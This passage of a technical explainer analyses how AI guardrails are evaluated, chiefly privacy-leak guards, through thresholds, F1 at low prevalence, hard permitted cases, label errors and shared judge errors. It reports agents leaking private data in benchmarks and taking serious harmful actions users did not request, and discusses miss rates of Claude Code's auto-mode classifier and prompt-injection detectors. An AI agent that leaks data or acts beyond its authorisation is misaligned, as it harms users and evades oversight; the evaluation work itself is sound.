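The difference was larger for Llama 3 (8B) after the researchers trained it as a safety guard. Reasoning raised its accuracy from about 77% to 81% but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

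To find out why, the researchers stopped models at each step of their reasoning and measured how likely they were to answer "unsafe". For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Reasoning also corrected many mistakes. Without it, Llama 3 (8B), before any safety training, wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With it, the model cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged only 63 new ones. But the remaining mistakes often have scores close to 1, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many of the harmful texts that the guard would otherwise catch.

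This isn't true of every task. On questions about Covid research, where the model had to detect answers that its source didn't support, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two methods can recover much of the loss. For Qwen2.5 (32B) on the safety datasets, the average had the highest accuracy, 82.2%, and a recall of 33.0% at a 1% false positive rate.

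These results could matter for privacy guards such as PrivacyChecker, which has a model reason about each flow of information before it decides. No published test seems to show whether this reasoning lowers privacy guards' recall at low false positive rates.

### Thresholds tuned for only some guards

Researchers can also change a ranking by choosing the best threshold for one guard and leaving another at its default. Suppose they tune Guard C but leave Guard D at the default of 0.5, and C has an F1 of 0.71 while D has 0.57. If they tune D as well, its F1 rises to 0.78 and it ranks above C.

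Choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data also tends to inflate that score, because the threshold partly fits chance features of the sample. A guard with a fixed threshold gets no such benefit.

Two studies of leaks between AI agents show how much a tuned threshold can matter on privacy data. Both use a language model to judge afterwards whether a message disclosed private information. The judge isn't a guardrail, but it also has a threshold and can miss leaks or flag messages that disclosed nothing private.

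*AgentLeak* (2026) tuned its judge on 200 hand-labelled passages, half of them leaks. F1 was highest, at 0.942, with a threshold of 0.70, but the false positive rate was above 5%. At 0.75, the false positive rate was 3.4% and recall was 0.896. The paper used 0.72 to keep the false positive rate below 5%. Some of the published figures may be averages, because a single test on exactly 100 passages that aren't leaks can't give a false positive rate of 3.4%.

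*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) applies the same threshold of 0.72 to a new sample and reports an F1 of 0.853. It also reports an F1 of 0.923 at a threshold of 0.50, which was chosen on that new sample. The published rates fit a sample with only 32 leaks, of which the judge caught 26 at 0.72 and 30 at 0.50, so the whole gain may come from four leaks.

A lower threshold may really suit the new data better, but only another sample could confirm it. Any threshold from 0.35 up to 0.60 would have given the same result, because no scores fell in that range.

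Thresholds from different studies aren't directly comparable either. The judge in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) rates leaks from 1 to 10 and flags those rated 9 or above. Models use rating scales differently, so a cutoff of 9 out of 10 isn't necessarily stricter than 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) uses a safer procedure to test SealCall, a safety check for AI agents. The researchers fixed the thresholds on separate calibration data before the test. They used ROC curves from the test data only to describe how well each method ranks safe and unsafe cases, not to choose a threshold.

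### Guards that only answer "allow" or "block"

A guard that returns only a verdict has a single point on the ROC plot. To compare it fairly with a guard that gives scores, a developer can match their false positive rates. Suppose Guard B returns only verdicts. It raises 10 false alarms on the 800 permitted actions. The developer sets Guard D's threshold to about 2.24, where it should also raise 10. Guard D then catches about 130 of the 200 violations, compared with 140 for Guard B.

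This comparison shows which guard is better only at a false positive rate of 1.25%. It also requires running both guards on the same permitted actions, because one set may produce many more false positives than another. Hsu and Berlin applied a version of this method to personal-data detectors, limiting each one to false positives on at most 0.1% of real conversations.

If the guard is a language model whose output probabilities are available, the developer can often recover a score. *TWGuard* (2026) describes such guards as having a fixed threshold, because they answer with a particular word instead of a number. Behind that word, however, the model has calculated a probability for each possible answer. Chegini and colleagues give the model the beginning of its answer, up to the point where the verdict belongs, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. The score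 is:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

For example, if the model gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "Safe" a probability of 0.63, the score is 0.30. A guard that always picks the more likely word would allow this text, but a guard with a threshold of 0.25 would flag it. The developer can use these scores to calculate recall and the false positive rate at any threshold.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is simpler than calculating a score from word probabilities, but it works less well. At a 1% false positive rate and without reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall was 30.6% with scores from word probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. On several datasets, recall with stated confidence was zero. Chegini and colleagues attribute the low recall to the model using only a few different numbers. For instance, if many harmless texts get a confidence of 95,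 no threshold can flag just a few of them.

Commercial services often don't return probabilities. Some return categories such as "low", "medium" and "high", which Tasawong and colleagues converted to numbers, giving a curve with only a few points. If a service accepts instructions, a developer can also tell it to flag a text only when it is, for example, 90% certain. On a dataset of real chatbot prompts, that instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% when the model reasoned first. Such instructions made less difference without reasoning.

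### Counting errors at the actual threshold

Even when scores are available, a mistake in the calculation can change a ranking. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) re-examined DonkeyRail, a guard against malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the documents the agent has read and flags replies that copy too much. Its developers had published results for 21 versions at a threshold of 0.5.

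Their code counted the errors at a threshold of 0.5 only if that exact value appeared among the thresholds on the ROC curve. Otherwise, it interpolated linearly between the false positive rates at the nearest thresholds above and below. For one version, this gave a false positive rate of 0.500. Xiao counted the errors directly and found 23 false alarms among 1,500 legitimate replies, a rate of 0.015.

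The large difference probably comes from how simple this version is. It checks a single measure of similarity against a cut-off, so it can give only two scores. Suppose those scores are close to 0 and 1. Any threshold between them, whether 0.5 or 0.9, flags the same replies, including 1.5% of the legitimate ones. A threshold below both scores flags every reply. Drawing a straight line from the 100% rate near 0 to the 1.5% rate near 1 therefore gives about 51% at a threshold of 0.5, where the actual rate is 1.5%.

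The correction also changed the order of the guards. The published false positive rates were 50.0% for this version and 2.2% for a more complex one that combines three measures. Direct counting gives 1.5% and 1.9%, so the simpler version raises slightly fewer false alarms. However, it misses 4 of the 1,495 attacks, while the more complex version misses none. The false positive rate changed for 19 of the 21 versions. The areas under the curves aren't affected, because they don't depend on any one threshold.

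Xiao also found that a false positive rate measured on one set of replies may not hold on another. A threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies produced 15 on 192 new replies that the same model wrote for different requests and documents. With replies from a second model, false alarms rose from none to 69.

### Differences that could be chance

A test set is a sample, so the ranking of two guards can also change by chance. Guard A caught 190 of 200 violations, a recall of 0.95. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.97, so a guard with a measured recall of 0.93 on a similar test might have a higher true recall.

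Estimates of low false positive rates are even less certain because they depend on very few actions. With 800 permitted actions, a rate of 1% means 8 false alarms, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.0%. To reach exactly 1%, a developer must place the threshold between the eighth- and ninth-highest scores among the permitted actions, so a few unusual actions can shift the threshold considerably.

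At an actual false positive rate of 0.5%, Guard C catches 28% of violations and Guard D catches 58%. At 2.0%, Guard C catches 48% and Guard D catches 68%. Guard D catches more violations at 0.5% than Guard C does at 2.0%, so its advantage at low false positive rates holds despite this uncertainty.

Guard C's advantage at a 30% false positive rate is less certain. Guard C catches about 186 of 200 violations and Guard D about 178, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference between their areas under the curve, 0.921 and 0.910, is also about as large as the standard error of each area on a test of this size.

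Running both guards on the same actions helps because the developer can look at the violations that only one guard catches. Suppose Guard C catches 8 violations that Guard D misses, and Guard D catches none that Guard C misses. If the guards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If Guard C alone catches 20 and Guard D alone catches 12, the gap is still 8, but a split at least this uneven would occur more than 20% of the time.

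An average over datasets can hide how small some of them are. Artificial Analysis gives its three datasets equal weight in the average F1, although one has 5,083 prompts and another, XSTest, has only 450, of which 200 are unsafe. If a guard misses 10 more of those 200 prompts, its recall on XSTest falls by 5 points, and its F1 on XSTest makes up a third of the final score.

These intervals are accurate only if the test cases are independent, and cases built from the same template usually aren't. In one of Xiao's tests, DonkeyRail flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, or 36%. If every reply is treated as independent, the interval is about 30% to 43%. But the replies came from only 24 request templates, and accounting for that widens the interval to between 22% and 52%. NeuroFilter's single-prompt test has the same problem, because its cases reuse only 80 prompts.

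## What happens to precision and F1 when leaks are rare?

A guard's precision depends partly on how common violations are among the actions it checks. If an agent rarely leaks, most of the guard's flags can be false alarms even if it flags only a small share of permitted actions. F1 falls along with precision, but more for some guards than for others. As leaks become rarer, one guard's F1 can therefore drop below another's even if their thresholds stay fixed.

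### Calculating precision at a new prevalence

Suppose a guard checks N actions, and a share p of them are violations. With a recall of R, it catches R × p × N leaks. It also raises FPR × (1 − p) × N false alarms, where FPR is its false positive rate. Dividing the caught leaks by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The same substitution in the formula for F1 gives:

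F1 = 2pR / (p + pR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The effect of prevalence is easier to see in the number of caught leaks per false alarm:

caught leaks per false alarm = p/(1 − p) × R/FPR

The ratio of caught leaks to false alarms is the ratio of leaking to safe actions multiplied by R/FPR, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. R/FPR is about 9 for Guard A and 56 for Guard B, the invented pair that tied at an F1 of 0.80. On a balanced test, leaking and safe actions are equally common, so Guard A catches about nine leaks for every false alarm. When 1% of actions leak, the ratio of leaking to safe actions is 1/99, and Guard A raises about 11 false alarms for every leak it catches.

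*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) uses this relationship to predict how a precision-recall curve and F-beta change with the mix of cases, and notes that the relationship doesn't seem to be well known. According to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), the problem usually arises because researchers keep every example they have of the rare class and discard much of the common one, which makes precision and F1 look better on the test set than they would in use.

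### Guards A and B as leaks become rarer

The table keeps both guards at their original thresholds, with recalls of 0.95 and 0.70 and false positive rates of 10.6% and 1.25%.

| Share of violations | Guard A: precision | Guard B: precision | Guard A: F1 | Guard B: F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
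| 10% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Guard A has the higher F1 when violations make up more than 20% of actions, and Guard B does when they make up less. So which guard scores higher can depend on the share of violations in the test set.

At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 actions include 100 leaks. Guard A misses 5 of them and raises about 1,050 false alarms, while Guard B misses 30 and raises about 124. Guard A's F1 is only 0.15, even though it catches 95% of leaks.

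Guard A can still be the better choice at 1%, despite its lower F1. It raises about 37 more false alarms than Guard B for each additional leak it catches, so someone who would answer 50 needless questions to prevent one leak should prefer Guard A.

### The same reversal in a real product

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a real two-stage check. Auto mode lets the company's coding agent act without asking permission each time, while a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. The classifier isn't a privacy guard, although it does block sending internal data outside, among other things. A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower stage that reasons step by step re-examines only what the filter flagged.

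On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and the two stages together had one of 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone too far, the filter missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. The formula turns these rates into F1 scores:

| Share of dangerous actions | Filter alone: F1 | Both stages: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
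| 1% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The filter's small lead when 50% of actions are dangerous is based on only 52 actions and could be chance. At the lower shares, the gap is far too large to be chance. Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use, so 0.1% is only an illustration. At that share, even a false positive rate of 0.4% means about five false alarms for every dangerous action caught.

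When violations are this rare, the number of actions a guard blocks is weak evidence of its value. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may well be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session of 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

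### When recall and the false positive rate carry over

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that prevalence affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate. A developer can therefore measure recall and the false positive rate on a balanced test and calculate precision for any other prevalence. This works only if the violations and the permitted actions in the new setting each resemble those in the test.

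The 9,000 calendar invitations in the earlier example don't meet that condition, because they are much easier to clear than the original 800 permitted actions. Adding them lowers prevalence to 2%. At that prevalence, the formula gives an F1 of 0.27 if Guard A's false positive rate is unchanged. Guard A's actual F1 stayed at 0.80 because its false positive rate fell.

Recall can shift in the same way. If Guard A misses every medical leak and catches all the others, as in the example on averages, its recall would be only 50% at a clinic where half of all leaks are medical.

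Synthetic tests raise this problem in practice. Auto mode missed 17% of the real actions that had gone too far, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't show how much synthetic data changes the miss rate. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on a later set of synthetic attacks shouldn't be taken as the rate on real traffic.

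Small measurement errors also matter more when leaks are rare. Guard B's false positive rate comes from 10 false alarms on 800 permitted actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.3%. Across that interval, precision varies only between 97% and 99% on a balanced test, but between about 24% and 51% at a prevalence of 1%.

### How often do agents leak?

No published study seems to measure what share of an agent's ordinary actions are privacy violations. The available rates come from benchmarks and are far above 1%.

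In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in which a user's calendar, messages and shopping list contain both information to share and information to withhold. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured how often agents acquire data outside the scope of their task, whether or not they pass it on. The table lists these alongside three tests of agents without a separate guard.

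| Test | What counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with a leak, one attempt | 32.5–94.4% |
| Goel and Gurevych | Scenarios with a leak | 13.7–98.3% |
| Wang and Zhang | Tasks with a leak | 33.4–58.8% |
| *PrivacyPeek* | Cases in which the agent acquired data it didn't need | 6.8–52.0% |
| Li and Xu | Tool calls with more sensitive data than the tool needs, despite privacy prompts | 36–76% |

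The first three rows count only disclosures that break a norm. The last two are broader, because an agent can read a file without passing it on, or give a trusted service slightly too much information without breaking a norm.

The leak rates probably overstate how often agents leak in everyday use, because researchers look for situations that cause leaks. Goel and Gurevych used a search algorithm that invents scenarios and tries them on stand-in agents. It favours scenarios in which the agent completes the task and leaks, and gives no credit when the agent refuses or fails. They therefore use the rates to compare agents, not to estimate leaks in deployment.

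Guo and colleagues instead rewrote ordinary instructions using ten patterns taken from real leaks. One pattern asks for a briefing that makes sense on its own, which makes the agent more likely to include nearby private details. They kept a protected item only if a language model judged its disclosure improper under three attitudes to privacy, so few borderline cases remain.

When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, leakage rose by only 4 to 19 percentage points. If every attempt had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, about 86% of tasks would leak at least once in five attempts. The small rise suggests that agents tend to leak on the same tasks each time. Prevalence would then depend heavily on which tasks people give the agent, and we can't learn that from a benchmark's mix of tasks.

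Other features of these tests lower the rates. One agent in Goel and Gurevych's test leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Many tests examine only the final output, but *AgentSCOPE* (2026) found across seven models that the vast majority of violations happen at earlier steps. Lahjouji and Colaco note that no benchmark follows data through a whole workflow under a stated policy, for example from a database into the agent's memory and later to another agent. Test records may also be shorter than real ones. In *CI-Work* (2026), which simulates office tasks, GPT-5 conveyed more of what it should when records were longer, but it also leaked more.

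The unit of counting may matter more than any of this. A guard on tool calls checks individual actions, while most benchmarks count whole tasks. If 32.5% of tasks contain one leaking action each, and a task takes 20 actions, only 1.6% of actions are violations. Counting units larger than a task can raise the rate. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) groups 5,873 tasks into 986 sequences, about six in each. If each task had an independent 1% chance of leaking, about 6% of sequences would contain a leak.

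The closest thing to a rate from real use comes from Anthropic, which examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share among all sessions is presumably much lower. The figures also cover every kind of harm, such as deleting data, and count sessions rather than actions.

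### The share of violations in guards' test sets

The share of violations varies widely across published tests of privacy guards. Half the examples in Poly-Guard are violations, as are half of the 200 passages that AgentLeak used to tune its judge. Guard A would have a higher F1 than Guard B on both, 0.92 to 0.82. In the HIPAA court cases, where 9.3% of disclosures are prohibited, Guard B would have the higher F1, 0.77 to 0.64. PriGuardAgent's abstract doesn't include the share of violations, so a reader can't tell from it which kind of guard would score higher on its test.

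When researchers test a guard on an agent's actual behaviour, the prevalence of leaks depends on the agent. In Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. If each guard's error rates stayed the same and it were scored once per scenario, Guard B would have the higher F1 with Claude and Guard A would have the higher F1 with Gemini. Guards like A will usually score higher on a benchmark designed to provoke leaks, because high recall counts for more when violations are common.

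Researchers who compare image-recognition systems faced a similar problem, since some objects appear in far more pictures than others. According to Williams, a group of them proposed in 2012 to calculate precision for every object at one standard ratio of positives to negatives. The same calculation would put F1 scores from different guard tests on a common prevalence, but it can't correct for differences in difficulty between their cases.

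### Permitted actions that look like violations

A hard permitted case is an action that resembles a violation but breaks no norm, such as Maria's email to her clinic. A calendar invitation with no personal details is an easy permitted case. In Claude Code, uploading code to a team's private repository is a hard case because it is routine but resembles uploading the same code to a public repository, which can be a leak. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code's guard check whether the destination is public before it decides.

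A guard's overall false positive rate is an average over both kinds, where h is the share of permitted actions that are hard:

FPR = h × FPR on hard cases + (1 − h) × FPR on easy cases

Suppose that 20 of the 800 permitted actions in Guard B's test are hard, and that all 10 of its false alarms are among them. Its false positive rate is then 50% on hard cases and zero on easy ones, or 1.25% overall. At a hospital, where messages about diagnoses are routine, perhaps one permitted action in ten is hard. Guard B's false positive rate there would be 5%, and at a prevalence of 1% its precision would be 12% instead of 36%. This weakness is hard to see in a test set full of easy cases, because they lower the average false positive rate without testing whether the guard can distinguish a message to the clinic from one to the employer.

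Test sets for privacy guards could include many more hard cases with little extra work. Goel and Gurevych's scenarios already list both what the agent must share and what it must withhold, and in some of them, whether the agent should share an item depends only on who would receive it.

### Evidence from prompt-injection detectors

The most detailed evidence on hard cases comes from tests of prompt-injection detectors, which look for text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, not for improper disclosures. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven of these detectors on ordinary prompts and on 1,472 hard harmless ones, which discuss security or AI instructions without trying to manipulate anything.

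The strongest detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test, where 53% of the prompts were attacks. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9985, so it ranked nearly every attack above nearly every harmless prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts but 38% of the hard ones.

Raising the threshold helped only partly. Among thresholds that still caught at least half of the attacks, the lowest false positive rate on the hard prompts was 15.5%, even though the researchers chose the threshold using the correct labels for those prompts. (The same passage says the detector just reaches a 10% target, which conflicts with this figure, perhaps because only one of the two is an average over the five training runs.) In one run, the detector gave 32% of the hard prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so a threshold high enough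 to avoid flagging them would also miss many attacks. But DistilBERT, a smaller model, met a 5% target while catching 79% of attacks.

Shire and Kim also calculated that the DeBERTa detector's precision falls from 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. These figures assume that all the harmless prompts are ordinary. If one in ten of the harmless prompts were hard, precision would be about 17% at a threshold of 0.5 when one prompt in 100 is an attack.

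The source of the hard cases also matters. Of the 1,472 prompts, 872 came from public collections and the researchers wrote the other 600 for the test. The table shows the share of each group that the detectors flagged.

| Detector | From public collections | Written for the test |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DeBERTa, after extra training on hard examples | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 8.3% | 41.0% |
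| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 23.7% | 9.7% |

ProtectAI's detector raises fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3 on one group of hard cases and more on the other, so the choice of hard cases can reverse a ranking. Extra training on 419 examples similar to the prompts written for the test removed almost all the false alarms on those prompts, but almost none on the prompts from public collections.

Shire and Kim caution that these are stress tests and don't predict false positive rates in deployment, which depend on how often real users write about security. Privacy guards may behave differently, but many of their tests also rely on invented scenarios. A guard trained on invented emails to clinics could pass a test made the same way and still block Maria's real email.

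## How far can the labels behind the scores be trusted?

Recall, precision and F1 compare a guard's verdicts with labels that mark which actions are violations. If a label is wrong, a guard loses points for a correct verdict or gains them for a mistake. Privacy labels are especially prone to error because people often disagree about whether a disclosure is proper.

### Where labels come from

Court rulings are probably the most authoritative source of labels. But a test based on them, such as the 214 HIPAA disclosures that Thornton and colleagues used, reflects what the law allows, which isn't always what a patient would consider proper. Suitable cases are also scarce. That test has only 20 prohibited disclosures, so one wrong label can change recall by about five percentage points.

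Some researchers start from written policies instead, as Kang and colleagues did for Poly-Guard. They set the label before a language model writes the example, so the label is wrong whenever an example meant to break a rule doesn't break it.

The author of a scenario can also decide which disclosures are proper. *PrivacyFlow*, a paper from Google Research and ETH Zurich, gives each sensitive fact in its test an allow-set, which lists the people who may know it. Telling anyone else is a violation. In one scenario, a plant sitter should receive the user's door code but none of the user's unrelated secrets. Allow-sets are easy to apply, but they leave out the terms on which information is shared. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, did most of the scenario writing, inventing the plots, characters and sensitive facts.

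In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from 1,350 invented scenarios and paid 599 crowd workers to label it. The workers compared two messages that agents had written for the same task. For each message, they marked whether it leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed.

Most tests that run an agent use a language model as the judge. In PrivacyLens, for instance, Mistral-7B, a small 2024 model, listed the sensitive facts in each scenario and also judged whether the agent had leaked them.

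### Why people disagree

In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) showed 94 people the replies that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written for 90 PrivacyLens scenarios. At least five people rated each reply. One email contained a temporary password in plain text. Two participants accepted this, while others said that nobody should send credentials by email. In another scenario, a message asking a childcare network for advice included the children's names. Three participants thought this violated privacy norms, and two thought the names were relevant to the request.

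These people had different norms, or different ideas of what the task needed, and don't seem to have been careless, so asking them to read more closely wouldn't have produced a single correct label. Tamber and colleagues likewise warn that averaging such judgments can hide legitimate disagreement.

A third study, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025), asked 677 people to rate how private 250 texts were, including blog posts, emails and medical questions. The table shows agreement between people in all three studies. Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa both correct for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

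| What people judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and privacy of GPT-5's replies | Alpha | 0.36 |
| How private a text is, from 1 to 5 | Alpha | 0.39 |
| Whether an agent's message leaks | Kappa | 0.56 |
| Whether an agent's message omits something | Kappa | 0.12 |

The first two rows come mostly from five-point scales and the last two from yes-or-no questions, so the two pairs of rows aren't directly comparable. The agreement on leaks may also be higher than it would be for everyday messages. Tamber and colleagues kept only pairs in which three language models all found a leak in at least one message, which probably removed many borderline cases.

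Kappa is low for omissions even though two annotators gave the same answer 75.8% of the time, almost as often as for leaks (78.4%). Annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something. Two people who marked that share at random would agree about 72% of the time, mostly on messages that neither had marked. Tamber and colleagues therefore attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of omissions.

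That explanation of the statistic doesn't make the labels reliable. By the same figures, when one annotator marked an omission, another did so only about 27% of the time, compared with about 81% for leaks. Annotators also didn't see the records the agent had read, so they would have struggled to notice anything missing from both messages. Labels of what an agent should have shared therefore seem much less reliable than labels of what it should have withheld, and a developer needs both to measure over-blocking.

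Language models agree with each other more than people do. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the alpha among five model judges was 0.78, but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly to moderately (0.24 to 0.68) with the participants' average rating. Meisenbacher and colleagues instead found that models matched the average rating very well, though not individual opinions.

The difference may come partly from the human ratings. About 55 people rated each text in the second study and about five rated each reply in the first, so the first study's averages are much noisier. Its participants also rated most replies favourably, which leaves less variation for a judge to predict. Even in the second study, models tended to rate texts as more private than people did. A judge with that tendency would label some permitted actions as violations.

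### Errors in published benchmarks

PrivacyFlow's developers found many such errors when they rechecked their results on PrivacyLens. PrivacyFlow is a defence that plans before the agent acts. It rates each item's sensitivity, records where the item came from and who would receive it, and simulates what each recipient could infer. It then carries out the plan, blocks it or asks the user. At first, an agent with PrivacyFlow passed 75.5% of the 493 scenarios, meaning that it completed the task without a detected leak. An agent without it passed 48.5%.

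The judge scored 91 of the PrivacyFlow cases as privacy failures. The developers examined them and attributed only 47 to the agent. They considered 9 highly ambiguous, and the other 35 were errors in the test cases or by the judge. After they also rechecked the cases scored as failures to complete the task, the pass rate rose to 86%.

If the recheck is right, about half of the apparent privacy failures weren't the agent's fault. But the developers rechecked their own system and looked only at cases that counted against it, so the recheck could only improve the score, as with OpenAI's label corrections for Privacy Filter. The developers also give no corrected score for the agent without PrivacyFlow. Faulty test cases would have lowered that agent's score too, so comparing 86% with 48.5% would probably exaggerate the benefit.

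Ambiguity was also common in the developers' own benchmark. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent, PrivacyFlow failed 292 tasks on privacy. A language model that reviewed these failures flagged 92 as ambiguous, because the user's request or earlier events arguably authorised the disclosure.

Tamber and colleagues warn more generally about benchmarks whose labels come from models. In one PrivacyLens scenario, a user asks her agent to email a fertility clinic "with the details they need for our consultation". The labels mark her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as sensitive. A guard that blocked this email would get credit for catching a leak, but it would be making the same mistake as one that blocked Maria's email to her neurologist.

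Their other example is CIMemories, a benchmark in which an agent draws on stored facts about a user. Its labels aren't public, so the researchers recreated them with GPT-5.5 and the benchmark's own script. The resulting labels mark a user's recovery from addiction as information the agent needs to share with a performance review committee.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of improper disclosures in the comparison, 2.6%, measured against labels it had written itself. The results don't clearly show that it benefited from writing the labels, since GPT-5.4-mini was close behind at 2.9%. GPT-5.5 also shared slightly fewer of the facts it had labelled as necessary than the much smaller Qwen3-8B did (46.3% against 47.4%). Tamber and colleagues, who present their own dataset as an alternative, give examples of bad labels in these benchmarks but don't estimate how common they are.

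### How a perfect guard can score 0.86

Suppose a test has 200 violations and 800 permitted actions, and the labellers miss 10% of the violations and mark 5% of the permitted actions as violations.

| | Labelled as a violation | Labelled as permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Really a violation | 180 | 20 |
| Really permitted | 40 | 760 |

A perfect guard flags all 200 real violations and nothing else. But 20 of those violations are wrongly labeled harmless, so they count as false alarms and precision is 0.90 (180/200). The 40 harmless actions wrongly labeled as violations count as missed leaks, so recall is 0.82 (180/220). The guard's F1 is 0.86, even though it made no mistakes.

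These error rates are plausible. If every message has a correct label and annotators make mistakes independently, 78.4% agreement on leaks means each annotator is wrong about 12% of the time. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong about 4% of the time.

Wrong labels distort scores more when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 actions include 100 violations and 9,900 permitted actions. If labellers correctly mark 90 of the violations but wrongly mark 495 of the permitted actions, a perfect guard gets a precision of 0.90, but a recall of only 0.15 (90/585) and an F1 of 0.26. Anyone who labels a realistic sample of an agent's actions therefore has to be especially careful not to mark permitted actions as violations.

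Label errors can also separate guards that would otherwise tie. Guards A and B both have an F1 of 0.80 when the labels are correct. With the label errors included, Guard A would score 0.71 and Guard B 0.68, assuming that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the guards'. A gap of two or three points between guards can therefore come from label errors alone.

A larger test set reduces chance variation but not the rate of label errors. Rechecking the labels of actions on which two guards disagree would help more, because where the guards agree, correcting a label changes their error counts equally.

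### Errors shared by a guard and its judge

On this test, a guard can score above 0.86 only by repeating some of the labellers' mistakes. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when the labels come from a language-model judge and the guard runs on a similar model.

Suppose a judge produced the labels in the table, and two guards each miss 20 violations and raise 40 false alarms. Both would have an F1 of 0.86 against correct labels. Against the judge's labels, the first guard would score 1.00 if it made exactly the same mistakes as the judge, and the second would score about 0.75 if its mistakes were unrelated to the judge's. A guard that made no mistakes would score 0.86 against the judge's labels, so it would rank below the first guard.

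Language models share some of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

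The researchers then had some of the models judge the others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when it gets the question wrong itself.

Adding more judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on judging how sentences relate in meaning. The panel was at most negligibly better than its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of automated judge.

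Errors that judges share also make differences between systems look more certain than they are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored these shared errors.

None of these four studies tested privacy guards, and the evidence from privacy tests is mixed. In PrivacyFlow's benchmark, Gemini models helped write the scenarios, judged the results and were among the agents tested. Without the defence, Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided leaks in 89.5% of tasks, only slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (88.2%). Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 at 83.4%. Tamber and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges in their tests. GPT-5.5 leaked least of the six proprietary models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked most.

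Shared errors could still be a bigger problem for guards than for agents. An agent may leak a fact while working on its task, even if the same model could detect the leak when asked to look for one. A guard, like the judge, has to decide whether a disclosure is improper. If both run on similar models, the same cases are likely to be difficult for both. This is an inference, and testing it directly would require labels that don't depend on a similar model.

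Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known correct answers. To do this for a guard, the developer would need human labels for some of the actions the guard flagged and some it allowed.

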